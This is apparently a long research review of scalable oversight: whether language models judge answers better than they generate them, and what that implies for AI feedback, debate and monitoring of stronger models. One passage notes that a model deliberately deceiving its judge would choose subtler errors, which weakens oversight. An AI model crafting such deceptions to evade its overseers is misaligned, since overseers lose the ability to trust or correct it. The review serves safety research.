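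Lu and colleagues noticed the apparent conflict with Song and colleagues and attributed it to the age of the models. Self-checking brought larger gains in the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. But the conflict is smaller than they suggest, because verifier gain is an absolute measure and Song and colleagues found no upward trend in the absolute gap either. The near-zero gain of the reasoning models still needs an explanation.

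### Do reasoning models already check themselves?

Lu and colleagues hypothesize that these models check their work while solving the problem, which leaves few errors for a separate check to find. To test this, they searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". They found at least one in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of outputs from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

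The difference is striking, but a keyword search counts a single "wait" as a check even if it has no effect. *First Try Matters* (2025) looked at what reasoning models do after reaching their first candidate answer. Most of their later reflections confirmed that answer, and usually fewer than 2% of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

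This weakens the hypothesis without refuting it. A model may do its useful checking earlier, while reasoning toward its first answer. But the result could also occur because these models tend to confirm their own answers. A model that confirms its first answer five times while reasoning will probably confirm it again when a researcher asks. In that case, the separate check adds nothing because it repeats the same mistake, not because earlier checks already caught the errors.

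Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, offers slight evidence for a cause other than checking during reasoning. Five models answered multiple-choice questions and then gave the probability that their choice was right, without writing any reasoning at either stage. Phalod measured how often a right answer got a higher probability than a wrong one, where 50% is chance. On difficult science questions, Qwen-7B reached 89%, compared with 56% for a simpler confidence score based on the probability it gave to its chosen option. On questions about common misconceptions, though, a distilled 8B DeepSeek model reached 49%, compared with 61% for the simpler score.

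The DeepSeek model had no chance to check its work while solving, so such checks can't explain why it judged its own answers poorly here. However, this is only one model, and a one-word verdict may not suit a model that has learned to reason at length. A more direct test would stop reasoning models at their first candidate answer and then ask for a separate check. If Lu and colleagues are right, the missing gain should reappear.

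Even if their hypothesis is only partly right, it changes what the gap measures. Suppose a reasoning model's first drafts are right 60% of the time, its own checks raise that to 75% before it gives an answer, and a separate check raises it to 76%. The gap is 1 point if measured from the final answer and 16 points if measured from the first draft. Measuring from the final answer counts most of the benefit of the model's judging as generation, even though the judging is no less useful.

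Generation and verification are still different activities in reasoning models, but the chain of thought can include both, so a score for final answers no longer measures generation alone. Researchers could separate the two in older models by asking for an answer and then for a verdict, but in reasoning models the measured gap depends on where in the chain of thought they decide that generation has ended.

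### Facts become recognisable before they become recallable

Song et al. and Lu et al. compared finished models, while *The Future of Facts* followed individual facts through training. The researchers invented 150 facts (for example, that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari) and trained eight models from four families on ten paraphrases of each fact. After every pass through the data, they tested whether each model could produce the right answer, accept it when shown it, and reject a wrong one.

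Every model learned to verify the facts before it could generate them. The gap between the two skills opened early and closed as both approached their maximum, except in one small model, Phi-4 Mini, where it remained throughout. Larger models generally learned faster. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to generate the original facts collapsed, while the ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off, so the gap reopened.

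This supports a version of the threshold reading that replaces model size with exposure to a fact, since judging starts to work after less exposure than generating does. But it contradicts the idea that the gap simply widens as models improve, because more training on the same fact eventually closes the gap.

The researchers looked for the same pattern in commercial models by asking about stock market prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, which differ in how much people write about them. Models could both generate and verify facts about well-covered recent events, and could often do neither for obscure ones. Between these extremes, they were better at verifying facts than generating them. On basketball games from around 2013, for example, GPT-5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time, but it accepted 80% of right scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones.

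*The Future of Facts* also reports that the gap is wider in smaller versions of these models. This is the opposite of a gap that grows with scale, but it may come from the scoring, because guessing earns about 50% on the judging test and about 0% on the generation test. If we rescale judging so that guessing earns 0 there too, the averages look quite different:

| Model | Generation | Judging | Reported gap (points) | Gap after rescaling (points) |
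|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 73% | 28 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 33 | −4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0% | 39% | 39 | −22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 18 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 20 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 31 | −2 |

GPT-5.4 nano has the largest reported gap even though it judged worse than chance, accepting 71% of wrong statements and only 49% of right ones. It also refused to answer many of the generation questions. In the other five models, the average gap almost vanishes after rescaling, as we would expect if a model either knows a fact or guesses. GPT-5.4 still has an 18-point gap on basketball games from around 2013, so it must have a negative gap on some of the other facts. The training experiments are better evidence of a gap, because their models judged well above chance but could generate almost no correct answers.

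Song and colleagues found no gap on factual questions. On Natural Questions, a trivia benchmark, filtering changed the accuracy of Qwen-2 models by less than one point. *The Future of Facts* suggests that those models had seen the facts often enough for the gap to close. That explanation doesn't fit very well, because the best Qwen-2 model answered only 41% of the questions correctly.

A better explanation is that the two tests give the model different answers to judge. *The Future of Facts* shows the model the right answer. Song and colleagues only let a model choose among its own answers, so it gains little from recognising an answer it rarely produces. If one sample in 100 is right, even a perfect judge that keeps a fifth of the samples can raise accuracy only to 5%. The same model could therefore recognise many facts that it can't recall and still show almost no gap when it filters its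 own answers.

A model that recognises right answers it can't produce could be useful as a judge in a debate, where another model might supply the right answer, but it would be much less useful for choosing among its own attempts.

### Can generation outrun understanding?

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) seems to challenge all of these results. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spend years sketching designs for a house, then answered a question by saying they had sketched only one design. The researchers propose that models learn to generate more effectively than they learn to understand, the reverse of the usual order in people.

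"The Generative AI Paradox" (West et al., 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 language datasets. On each one, the models wrote answers and also picked the right answer from several options. On 10 of the 13, at least one model beat people at writing answers but did worse than people at picking them. On 7, both models did.

The hypothesis compares models with people, so these results don't show that models generate better than they judge. Suppose a person writes a good answer 80% of the time and picks the right option 95% of the time, while a model scores 85% and 90%. The model has a positive gap of 5 points, but it also satisfies the paradox because it generates better than the person and judges worse. Similarly, in the image experiments, the judging models picked the right image more often than the image generator produced an acceptable one, but less often than people did.

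A more serious challenge is that GPT-4, when asked to pick the right summary of a news article, was correct 100% of the time if the wrong options were about something else, but only 19% of the time if they contained subtle errors. People were accurate in both cases. Since raters generally judged GPT-4's own responses to be correct, it could apparently write a good summary more reliably than it could pick one out from carefully chosen bad ones.

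The size of the gap, and even its sign, depends on who chooses the wrong answers. Song and colleagues used models' unintentional mistakes. A model trying to deceive its judge would choose subtler errors, so a gap measured on unintentional mistakes could overstate how well oversight would work. The researchers expected the paradox to be stronger in weaker models, and they often saw it more clearly in GPT-3.5 than in GPT-4, but two models are too few to establish a trend with scale.

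### Factual, computational and aesthetic gaps

*The Future of Facts* divides gaps into three kinds, which helps show where these studies really disagree. A factual gap is the difference between recognising a fact and recalling it. A computational gap arises when checking a solution takes less work than finding one, as in Sudoku. An aesthetic gap arises when a model can tell which of two stories is better but can't write one as good.

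The dispute about **factual gaps** is partly real. Both studies examined recall, but only one found a gap. The difference between their tests may explain this, but nobody has run both tests on the same facts and models. More reasoning doesn't close the gap. It barely changed the commercial models' generation scores, probably because a model can't work out a basketball score that it doesn't remember.

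For **computational gaps**, checking during reasoning could plausibly replace a separate judge, since a model can find and fix an arithmetic error by itself. Most of Song and colleagues' evidence concerns gaps of this kind, as do the benchmarks on which Lu and colleagues found the largest gains. The two studies are compatible if the relative gap grows in base models and reasoning training then closes much of it.

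Even when answers are easy to check in theory, models may not judge them better than they generate them. Song and colleagues tested models on 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles. Filtering raised Qwen-2 72B's accuracy from 9% to 26%, a far larger improvement than on maths, but most models gained nothing. Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B both solved just under 2% of the puzzles and had similar scores on school maths, yet filtering raised Llama 3.1's accuracy by 5.5 points and lowered Llama 3's by 0.8. These figures may be noisy because the models solved so few puzzles, but the difference is hard to explain by general capability or by the rules of Sudoku.

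Limited evidence suggests that **aesthetic gaps** widen with scale. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3 models write several short stories, compare them in pairs and select the best. GPT-5.2 then judged whether the selected story was better than an ordinary one from the same model. The 8B model gained more from selection than the 4B model, however many stories they wrote. But this compares only two models, and because stories have no correct answer, the larger model may have gained more because its taste is closer to GPT-5.2's.

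Motwani and colleagues' training results also show that a model can keep improving from its own judging beyond the first few rounds. When they rewarded a 4B model's stories using a fixed list of criteria, progress stopped within a few hundred training steps. When they then used a frozen copy of the model as the judge and added a new criterion every 100 steps, the stories kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. Human readers preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's in 70.5% of comparisons. How much a model can learn from its own judging therefore depends partly on what researchers ask it to judge.

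*The Generative AI Paradox* doesn't clearly belong to any of the three kinds of gap, because its tests mix facts, reasoning and writing. Its comparison with people is consistent with all the other results. Its finding about subtle errors is harder to dismiss and could apply to any kind of gap.

### What is left of the gap reading?

A single number for each model's gap between judging and generating can't predict how much a method will help. Changing the prompt turned the gap for Qwen-1.5 14B from negative to positive. With larger models, the relative gap can rise while the absolute gap stays flat, so the two measures lead to different predictions about whether a safety method will work better at scale.

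The direction of the trend is also a problem for this reading. If the benefit of AI feedback followed the absolute gap in self-judging, the strongest reasoning models should benefit least. That may be true when a model is trained on its own verdicts, but it is weak evidence about methods that use a different judge, because the same reasoning models gained the most when they checked answers from other model families.

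For a particular judge, generator, task and prompt, the gap does indicate how much filtering will help, as Lu and colleagues' resampling test suggests. But the gap is itself a measure of how much filtering helps, so this prediction is close to circular. Song and colleagues' training experiments are a slightly harder test, and the gap predicted their results imperfectly. After one round, the 7B and 14B models improved by more than their gap, because training had also taught them to put their answers in the required format.

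None of these studies tested whether a gap measured by filtering predicts the benefit of critique assistance or debate. Until someone does, a judge's rates of accepting right and wrong answers are a better basis for prediction than the gap. The gap combines those rates with the generator's accuracy and can stay the same while all three change.

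## Is judging a different skill from solving?

How often a judge accepts right and wrong answers depends partly on how skilled it is at judging. If that skill is the same as solving ability, a capability score already includes it, and the verification asymmetry can't improve the prediction of which safety methods work. But if a model can be good at solving and poor at judging, or the reverse, its judging is worth testing even when we already have its capability score.

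### Better solvers are usually better judges

*CriticBench* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 models on maths, commonsense questions, symbolic puzzles, coding and simple algorithmic tasks such as counting objects. The models answered questions and also judged about 3,800 answers from a fixed collection. *CriticBench* calls the judging task critique, but it scores only the verdict, so it measures discrimination. The paper concluded that answering and judging improve together linearly, at nearly the same rate, even though the models had little training in judging.

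The points are quite scattered around that line. Across the 15 general-purpose models, the average scores for generation and judging correlate at about 0.80, or 0.67 without GPT-4, which was far ahead on both. Phi-2 and Mistral 7B answered a similar share of questions correctly (45% and 47%), but Phi-2 scored 26% as a judge and Mistral scored 56%. Lin, Gou and colleagues suggest that Phi-2's training, which relied heavily on textbook-style material, taught it to reason but not to judge. The other two models, Auto-J and UltraCM, were specially trained to critique. With only 13 billion parameters, they scored 65% and 61%. GPT-3.5 scored 51% when it also reasoned before its verdict, and 70% when it gave the verdict immediately.

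The judging score also depends on how often a model calls an answer wrong. It is an F1 score, which combines the share of flagged answers that are really wrong with the share of wrong answers that are flagged. About 52% of the answers in the collection were wrong, so a judge that flagged half of them at random would score 51%. One that flagged every answer would score 68%, higher than every general-purpose model except GPT-4 scored with worked examples in the prompt. Vicuna 13B, which flagged only 5% of answers when it reasoned first, scored 12%. Some of the apparent improvement in judging may therefore come from models rejecting more answers.

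Two papers from 2025 also suggest that judging and solving are closely related skills. According to Zhou and colleagues, Tan and colleagues found that models' ability to pick the better of two answers correlates with their ability to solve the same problems, and Krumdick and colleagues found that judges do much worse on questions they can't answer themselves.

### Why does agreeing make a judge look good?

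*Do Before You Judge* (Lin et al.) tested 11 judges on 21 tasks and again found that models that solved more problems were generally better judges, and that every judge did much better on the questions it could answer. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, Llama 3.1 405B's judging score was 89% on questions it had answered correctly and 33% on those it had got wrong.

A judge with no skill at all could produce the same two numbers. The score is again F1, but this time it rewards accepting right answers instead of flagging wrong ones. If a judge accepts everything and a share p of the answers are right, then

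F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

Questions that the judge can answer tend to be easy, so other models usually get them right too. If 80% of the answers to those questions are right, the judge scores 89% on them. If only 20% of the answers to the other questions are right, it scores 33% on those.

The real judges had some skill, but they accepted too many answers. The share they accepted exceeded the share that was right by 11 to 22 percentage points on MMLU-Pro and by 23 to 36 points on creative writing tasks. Knowing the right answer did not always help them reject a wrong one. When Llama 3.1 405B or Mistral Medium 3 had solved an MMLU-Pro question and another model had not, their judging score was still only about 60%.

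Because of this leniency, Lin and colleagues relied on partial correlations between solving and judging, holding the correctness of the judged answer constant. They also tried giving each judge its own earlier answer as a reference.

| Test | Average partial correlation, 11 judges | Range | Average with the judge's own answer as a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.21 | 0.06 to 0.38 | 0.47 |
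| MMLU-Pro | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 0.53 |
| MT-Bench (creative writing) | 0.28 | 0.12 to 0.46 | 0.79 |

Without the reference, 25 of the 33 correlations were below 0.3 and none was above 0.5. Lin and colleagues conclude that the ability to judge is "largely independent" of the ability to generate.

### Could a single skill produce such weak correlations?

That conclusion goes too far, because correlations between single right-or-wrong results are usually low. Suppose a model has only one skill, so that its chance of solving a question always equals its chance of judging an answer to it correctly. This chance is 90% for half of the questions and 50% for the rest. On any particular question, the model may still happen to succeed at one task and fail at the other. The correlation between the two results is the variance of the chances divided by the variance of a single result:

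0.04 / (0.7 × 0.3) = 0.19

This is close to the averages in the table, even though the model has only one skill. A better test would repeat both tasks many times on each question, which would remove most of the luck, and then correlate the success rates.

The higher correlations in the last column don't show that judging and solving are the same skill either. A judge that compares an answer with its own will tend to judge correctly when its own answer is right, which raises the correlation between judging and solving accuracy.

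On MMLU-Pro, the reference improved judging only for models that answered more than about half of the questions correctly. Weaker solvers judged better without it, perhaps because they could notice a mistake in someone else's reasoning without knowing the answer. But lenient judges get higher F1 scores, and a wrong reference makes a judge reject right answers, so the scoring could also explain this result.

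The results of *CriticBench* are similarly ambiguous. Every model correctly judged many answers that it could not correct, to questions that it could not answer itself. Some of these successes must be lucky guesses, since there are only two possible verdicts. Models also misjudged answers to some questions that they answered correctly themselves. Lin, Gou and colleagues found that both kinds of inconsistency were less common in larger models. If that trend continues, a separate measure of judging will add less and less information to a capability score.

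### Easy, medium and hard problems

Zhou and colleagues avoided the problem of leniency by scoring judges on balanced accuracy. Their 15 models judged one another's answers to about 4,400 problems in maths, general knowledge and reasoning about short texts. Across all the problems, better solvers were clearly better judges.

The pattern changed when they grouped the problems by the average success rate of the 15 models:

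- On medium problems, which the models solved 40–50% of the time, judging rose with solving in nearly a straight line, with a correlation above 0.9.
- On hard problems, with a success rate of 10–30%, judging in maths improved at first and then levelled off at about 65%. In the other two subjects, better solvers were hardly better judges at all.
- On easy problems, with a success rate of 80–90%, the line was straight until models solved about 90% of the problems. Beyond that, small improvements in solving came with large improvements in judging.

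One reason is that judges often compare an answer with their own solution. That solution is more often wrong on harder problems, which leads them to reject right answers. Zhou and colleagues found this mistake in 39% of the cases in the hard group where a judge had rejected a right answer.

A judge that only solved the problem itself and accepted answers matching its own would need little skill beyond solving. It would reject many right answers on problems it couldn't solve, and would accept a wrong answer only when it had made the same mistake. The judges in this study tended to err toward accepting answers. They accepted more than 70% of right answers in most pairings, and often accepted wrong ones too. Seeing an answer probably influences the judge's own working. A model solving a problem from scratch doesn't have to resist a plausible but wrong argument, so doing that could be a separate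 skill.

Judging is also harder when the generator is stronger. On maths problems, Qwen2.5 72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3 32B. Weak generators make obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves. Strong ones may make a single mistake early, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it.

The difference can greatly affect how much a judge improves accuracy. Suppose a generator is right 80% of the time and the judge accepts 95% of its right answers. If the judge rejects 68% of the wrong ones, accuracy among the accepted answers is 92%. If it rejects only 17%, accuracy is 82%. The judge's ability to solve problems is the same in both cases, so the judge's capability score alone can't predict the benefit, though adding the generator's score might.

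The results on hard problems challenge the capability hypothesis more, because people most need help with oversight on those problems. However, a problem counts as hard here only because these models usually failed to solve it. It may be of medium difficulty for newer models, and better solvers may then be better judges again. To test this, researchers would have to give the same problems to much stronger models and see whether judging improves again.

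### What if judging really were solving?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied an extreme case in which judging was the same task as solving. They used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the answer key for marking other models, so the judge never read an argument or looked for a flaw.

A judge that marks answers correct when they match its own gives too much credit to models weaker than itself. Suppose the judge is right on 80% of questions, and a weaker model is right on 60%, all of which the judge also gets right. Both are wrong on the remaining 20%. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the judge wrongly credits the weaker model with another 12% of all questions, raising the model's score from 60% to 72%.

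By contrast, the judge scores a stronger model too low. If the model answers 90% of questions correctly, including the 80% that the judge gets right, the judge marks it wrong on the 10% that only the model can answer. Both the model and the judge are wrong on the last 10%, but they give the same wrong answer often enough to add 6 points to the model's score, bringing it to 86%. The stronger model's true accuracy is 30 points higher than the weaker model's, but its score from the judge is only 14 points higher.

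When two models on a 71-model leaderboard both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement could be due to errors in the answer key, which would mark two models wrong for giving the same correct answer.

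A more capable judge that works by matching answers therefore makes fewer mistakes, but it shares more of its remaining mistakes with other strong models, and it can't catch the mistakes it shares. The skill that would help most is noticing a flaw in an answer the judge would have given itself. These experiments can't show whether models have that skill, because the judge had no chance to use it.

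### Can models judge research?

All these tests used questions with an agreed answer or, for creative writing, a human preference. AI safety research often has no agreed answer, but the plan to have AI systems do alignment research depends on somebody being able to judge that research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can pick the better of two proposals for safety research.

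Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in response to questions such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed a test for. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals that a single researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. A model is correct if it prefers the same proposal as that researcher. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with that preference 77% of the time.

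The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%. The other 18 scored within the range expected from guessing, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which Baig and colleagues describe as at the frontier on general agent tests.

In November 2026 Sarah Wang ran the benchmark again with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance. That model is very capable by other measures. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* reports that it matches Claude Fable 5.2, the successor to Fable 5, on the ECI, an index that combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it also beats GPT-6 Astra by 9 percentage points on a test of scientific work.

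Judging appears to stay the same as capability rises, but 92 pairs is a small sample. A model that guessed would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of cases, and the real uncertainty is larger because the pairs reuse the same 50 proposals. Even Fable 5's score could be luck, since the best of 19 models would score about 60% on average if each had consistent preferences unrelated to quality or to the other models' preferences. However, Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and improved by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time, which is some evidence against luck.

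The small sample also makes it hard to say whether newer models are getting worse. A score slightly below 50% is compatible with guessing, and so is a fall from 60% to 50% between two models. The comparison with people is firmer, because the human estimate comes from 85 pairs and the 17-point difference is about two and a half times its standard error.

Errors in the human labels don't explain much of that difference. This estimate assumes that every pair has a truly better proposal and that all researchers are equally good at recognising it. If two researchers agree 77% of the time, each must be right about 87% of the time, because 0.87² + 0.13² is about 0.77. A perfect judge would then agree with the labels 87% of the time, and a model that scores 60% would be right about 64% of the time. Label errors make the model look slightly worse than it is, but it would still be far behind the researchers.

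A more serious problem is that models may be judging the wrong thing. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, but the models often did. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. To average 60% overall, it must have scored about 25% on the 18 pairs in which they answered the same question. A model that merely lacked judgement would get about half of those right, so 25% suggests it was consistently applying a different standard. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points.

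This bias could also explain a score below chance. A model that guessed at random on the 74 pairs and scored 25% on the other 18 would get 45% overall. Astra may therefore be worse at following this instruction than at recognising good research. If so, better prompts or a little training could help a lot.

The researchers and the models might also have done better with more time. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about 10 minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and pointed out that Fable 5 wrote very little reasoning and couldn't search the web.

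*LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* describes an earlier benchmark that also showed little connection between capability and skill at judging research. Models compared the core ideas of 38 papers on reinforcement learning, and the researchers checked the resulting ranking against how quickly each paper had gained citations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 did about as well as some weaker open models. However, citations are a poor measure of quality, and 38 papers is another small sample.

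Other research skills have improved quickly. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of machine-learning experiments, which a separate coding agent carried out. The best model, Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing power as the best human expert to reach the same result. By this measure, the leading models have doubled their advantage about every three months since December 2025. Models in *TasteVal* see the results of each experiment before they design the next one, so they can find out that an idea is bad by trying it, whereas in *TASTE* they have to recognise a bad idea without any results.

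Designing experiments to raise a score is a different task from writing a good safety proposal, so the two benchmarks don't show that models can do research but can't judge it. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to proposal writing. It gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with research published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of that research but fell far behind on specific methods. So models may be weak at both writing and judging proposals, perhaps because neither task gives them quick feedback.

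*TASTE* is therefore moderate evidence that a general capability score is a poor guide to how well a model judges research. It is much weaker evidence that judging has fallen behind generation, because Baig and colleagues did not compare how well the same models write proposals. Their results also cast some doubt on the asymmetry hypothesis. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed on which of two answers to the same question was better only 53% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. All the proposals came from one model and may have been similar in quality, but the researchers were experienced and were judging work in their own field.

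## What happens when the judge changes and the generator does not?

A benchmark such as *TASTE* measures how well a model judges, but not whether better judging makes a safety method work better. To find that out, researchers have to run the method with different judges and the same generator. Several teams have done this with AI feedback and debate, mostly to learn how weak a judge would suffice.

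### A poor judge can train a good summariser

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) trained PaLM 2 XS, a small Google model, to summarise Reddit posts. The model first learned to imitate summaries written by Reddit users. It then trained with AI feedback, in which a reward model learned to predict a judge's choices between pairs of summaries. People compared the resulting model's summaries with those of the version trained only to imitate.

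| Judge | Agreement with human preferences | How often people preferred the trained summariser |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L (large) | 78.0% | 71% |
| PaLM 2 S (small) | 73.8% | – |
| PaLM 2 XS (extra small) | 62.7% | 68% |

Both hypotheses predict that larger models agree with people more often, but the last column is more surprising. The smallest judge's agreement with people was 12.7 points above the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 28 points for the largest judge. Yet the summariser trained on the smallest judge's verdicts scored 18 points above an even split, compared with 21 for the one trained on the largest judge's. That difference was not statistically significant.

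Random mistakes probably cancel out when a reward model learns from thousands of verdicts. If a judge is right 62.7% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the majority of 25 verdicts is right about 90% of the time. Consistent mistakes, such as preferring a summary because of its position, don't cancel out. The smaller judges were especially prone to this preference, which Lee and colleagues countered by showing every pair in both orders.

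How training used the judge's verdicts mattered at least as much as the judge's size. When PaLM 2 XS scored each summary from 1 to 10 during training, without a reward model, people preferred the resulting summariser 74% of the time, 6 points more than when the same judge was used with a reward model. Neither a capability score nor a test of judging would have predicted this difference.

Lee and colleagues also tried direct scoring on helpful dialogue, where the judge and the starting generator were exactly the same model. People preferred the trained model to the original 66% of the time. No stronger model was involved, so the improvement must have come from the model's ability to tell its better answers from its worse ones.

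Lee and colleagues also trained two summarisers that differed only in how closely the judge's verdicts matched human preferences. The one trained on the closer matches won significantly more often. This comes close to changing only the judging, but they warn that two models are too few for a firm conclusion.

### Is a strong judge just a strong model?

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, offered a more modest explanation for many of AI feedback's successes. Developers of open models typically trained them in two steps. The model first imitated a teacher's answers, often from GPT-3.5, and then GPT-4 judged pairs of answers. Since GPT-4 was the stronger model and was used only in the second step, the improvement might have come from its general strength and had little to do with judging.

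To test this, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 write the answers for the first step too. They trained several base models on the same prompts and used GPT-4 to compare the trained models' answers with those of an older model. AI feedback could add more than 10 percentage points to the win rate of a model that had first been trained to imitate GPT-3.5. But training a model only to imitate GPT-4 worked as well or better for every base model, and adding GPT-4's feedback after that improved the win rate little or not at all. The results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4.

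These results favour the capability hypothesis. A method without a judge did as well as a method with one, and GPT-4 was at least as useful for writing answers as for judging them. A developer could have predicted the outcome from how strong each model was, without knowing whether judging is easier than writing.

Comparing two answers may even take a language model more computation than writing one, because the model has to read both.

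However, GPT-4 was much better than the models in training at both writing and judging, so the experiments couldn't show whether GPT-4 can judge answers it could not write. The results also may not generalise to the cases for which researchers want AI feedback, where no stronger model is available to imitate.

Sharma and colleagues' explanation also concerns the generator more than the judge. They simulated a task with 100 possible answers, in which the teacher's answers were typically around the 80th percentile for quality and the student's around the 40th. Accurate preferences improved the student, but not to the teacher's level, because even a perfect judge can only choose among the answers the student produces, and the student almost never produced one that good.

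The same-size results show that capability borrowed from a stronger judge can't be the whole explanation. In the summarisation experiment, people preferred the summaries of a model trained with AI feedback to Reddit users' own 79% of the time, but this could be because the users' summaries, which the model had learned from, were not very good. That doesn't explain the dialogue experiment, where the model improved on itself. AI feedback can therefore work without a stronger judge, but a success with a stronger judge is poor evidence that judging was responsible.

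### The same debates in front of different judges

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave two copies of GPT-4 Turbo a science-fiction story, typically about 5,000 words long, and had them argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge never saw the full story, but the debaters could quote from it, and software marked which quotations were genuine.

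| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The adviser in the middle column argued for the wrong answer half the time. Debate raised accuracy by 28 points for both kinds of judge, but people were more accurate throughout, so the same gain removed a larger share of their errors (70% compared with 54%).

Khan and colleagues then gave identical transcripts to several model judges. More capable judges were more accurate after reading a debate, but hardly more accurate after reading one adviser's argument. This counts against the claim that stronger models make every method work better. The judges and the expert model were the same in both cases, but the judges' extra capability helped much only when a debater pointed out what was wrong with an argument.

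Another comparison kept the judge, debaters and questions the same and changed only the evidence. GPT-4 Turbo judged most accurately when debaters could only quote the story, less accurately when they could both quote and argue, and least accurately when they could only argue. As the task reading predicts, debate worked better when the judge could rely on verified evidence. But the quotations also gave the judge information about the story that it couldn't have got otherwise, so checkability wasn't the only thing that changed.

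*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether debate helps when nobody hides anything from the judge. It used 128 questions from each of nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued both sides in front of four different judges. The table compares each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when it answered alone.

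| Judge | Debater has an article the judge can't see | Text questions with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

On tasks that normally hid the article, every judge did best when given it to read. Much of debate's earlier success may therefore have come from giving judges information from the article, which is useful but has little to do with whether judging is easier than answering.

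The gain in the last column doesn't keep rising with the judge's strength, so it doesn't fit a simple capability hypothesis. Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the debates, while Gemini Pro 1.5 had little to learn because it was as strong as the debaters. Letting the judges reason in writing before the verdict usually made no difference or made them less accurate, perhaps because they then paid less attention to the debaters' better arguments.

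The pattern is no simpler with newer models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of 100 questions about little-known science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Judges chose between two statements before and after reading the debate. The human judges started below chance because the experiment deliberately included people with mistaken beliefs about the topic.

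| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The two models' first answers suggest that they had similar knowledge of the topics, yet the debates helped GPT-5.2 and possibly harmed Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4's decline alone could be due to chance (p = 0.068). If the reported p-values come from ordinary two-sided tests, the two models' changes differ by about 2.7 standard errors, which is harder to attribute to chance, although Carro and colleagues ran more than 40 experiments with models. A supporter of the capability hypothesis can answer that GPT-5.2 is more capable overall. But then a model's ability to answer a question is a poor guide to whether a debate about it will help.

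A correct verdict also doesn't show that the judge understood the debate. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2026) points out that most oversight studies check whether the judge reached the right verdict, and pay far less attention to whether it found the real flaw. A judge that rejects a wrong answer for a bad reason may fail on harder problems. One of the paper's datasets contains arguments that reach the right verdict about a program but misidentify the bug, so it could be used to test for this.

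### Does general capability predict who judges debates well?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, compared 13 models as both judges and debaters. Their measure of general capability was the Chatbot Arena rating, which comes from people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. They then gave each model separate ratings for judging and debating, on the scale that chess players use. If the judge's rating is J and the debaters' rating is D, then

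P(judge is right) = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − J)/400))

A judge rated 100 points above the debaters would be right 64% of the time.

Engels and colleagues expect skill at any such game to stay flat until a model reaches a minimum level of general capability, then rise linearly with capability, and level off when further capability no longer helps. This is a more precise version of the capability hypothesis because it lets each task have its own starting point and slope.

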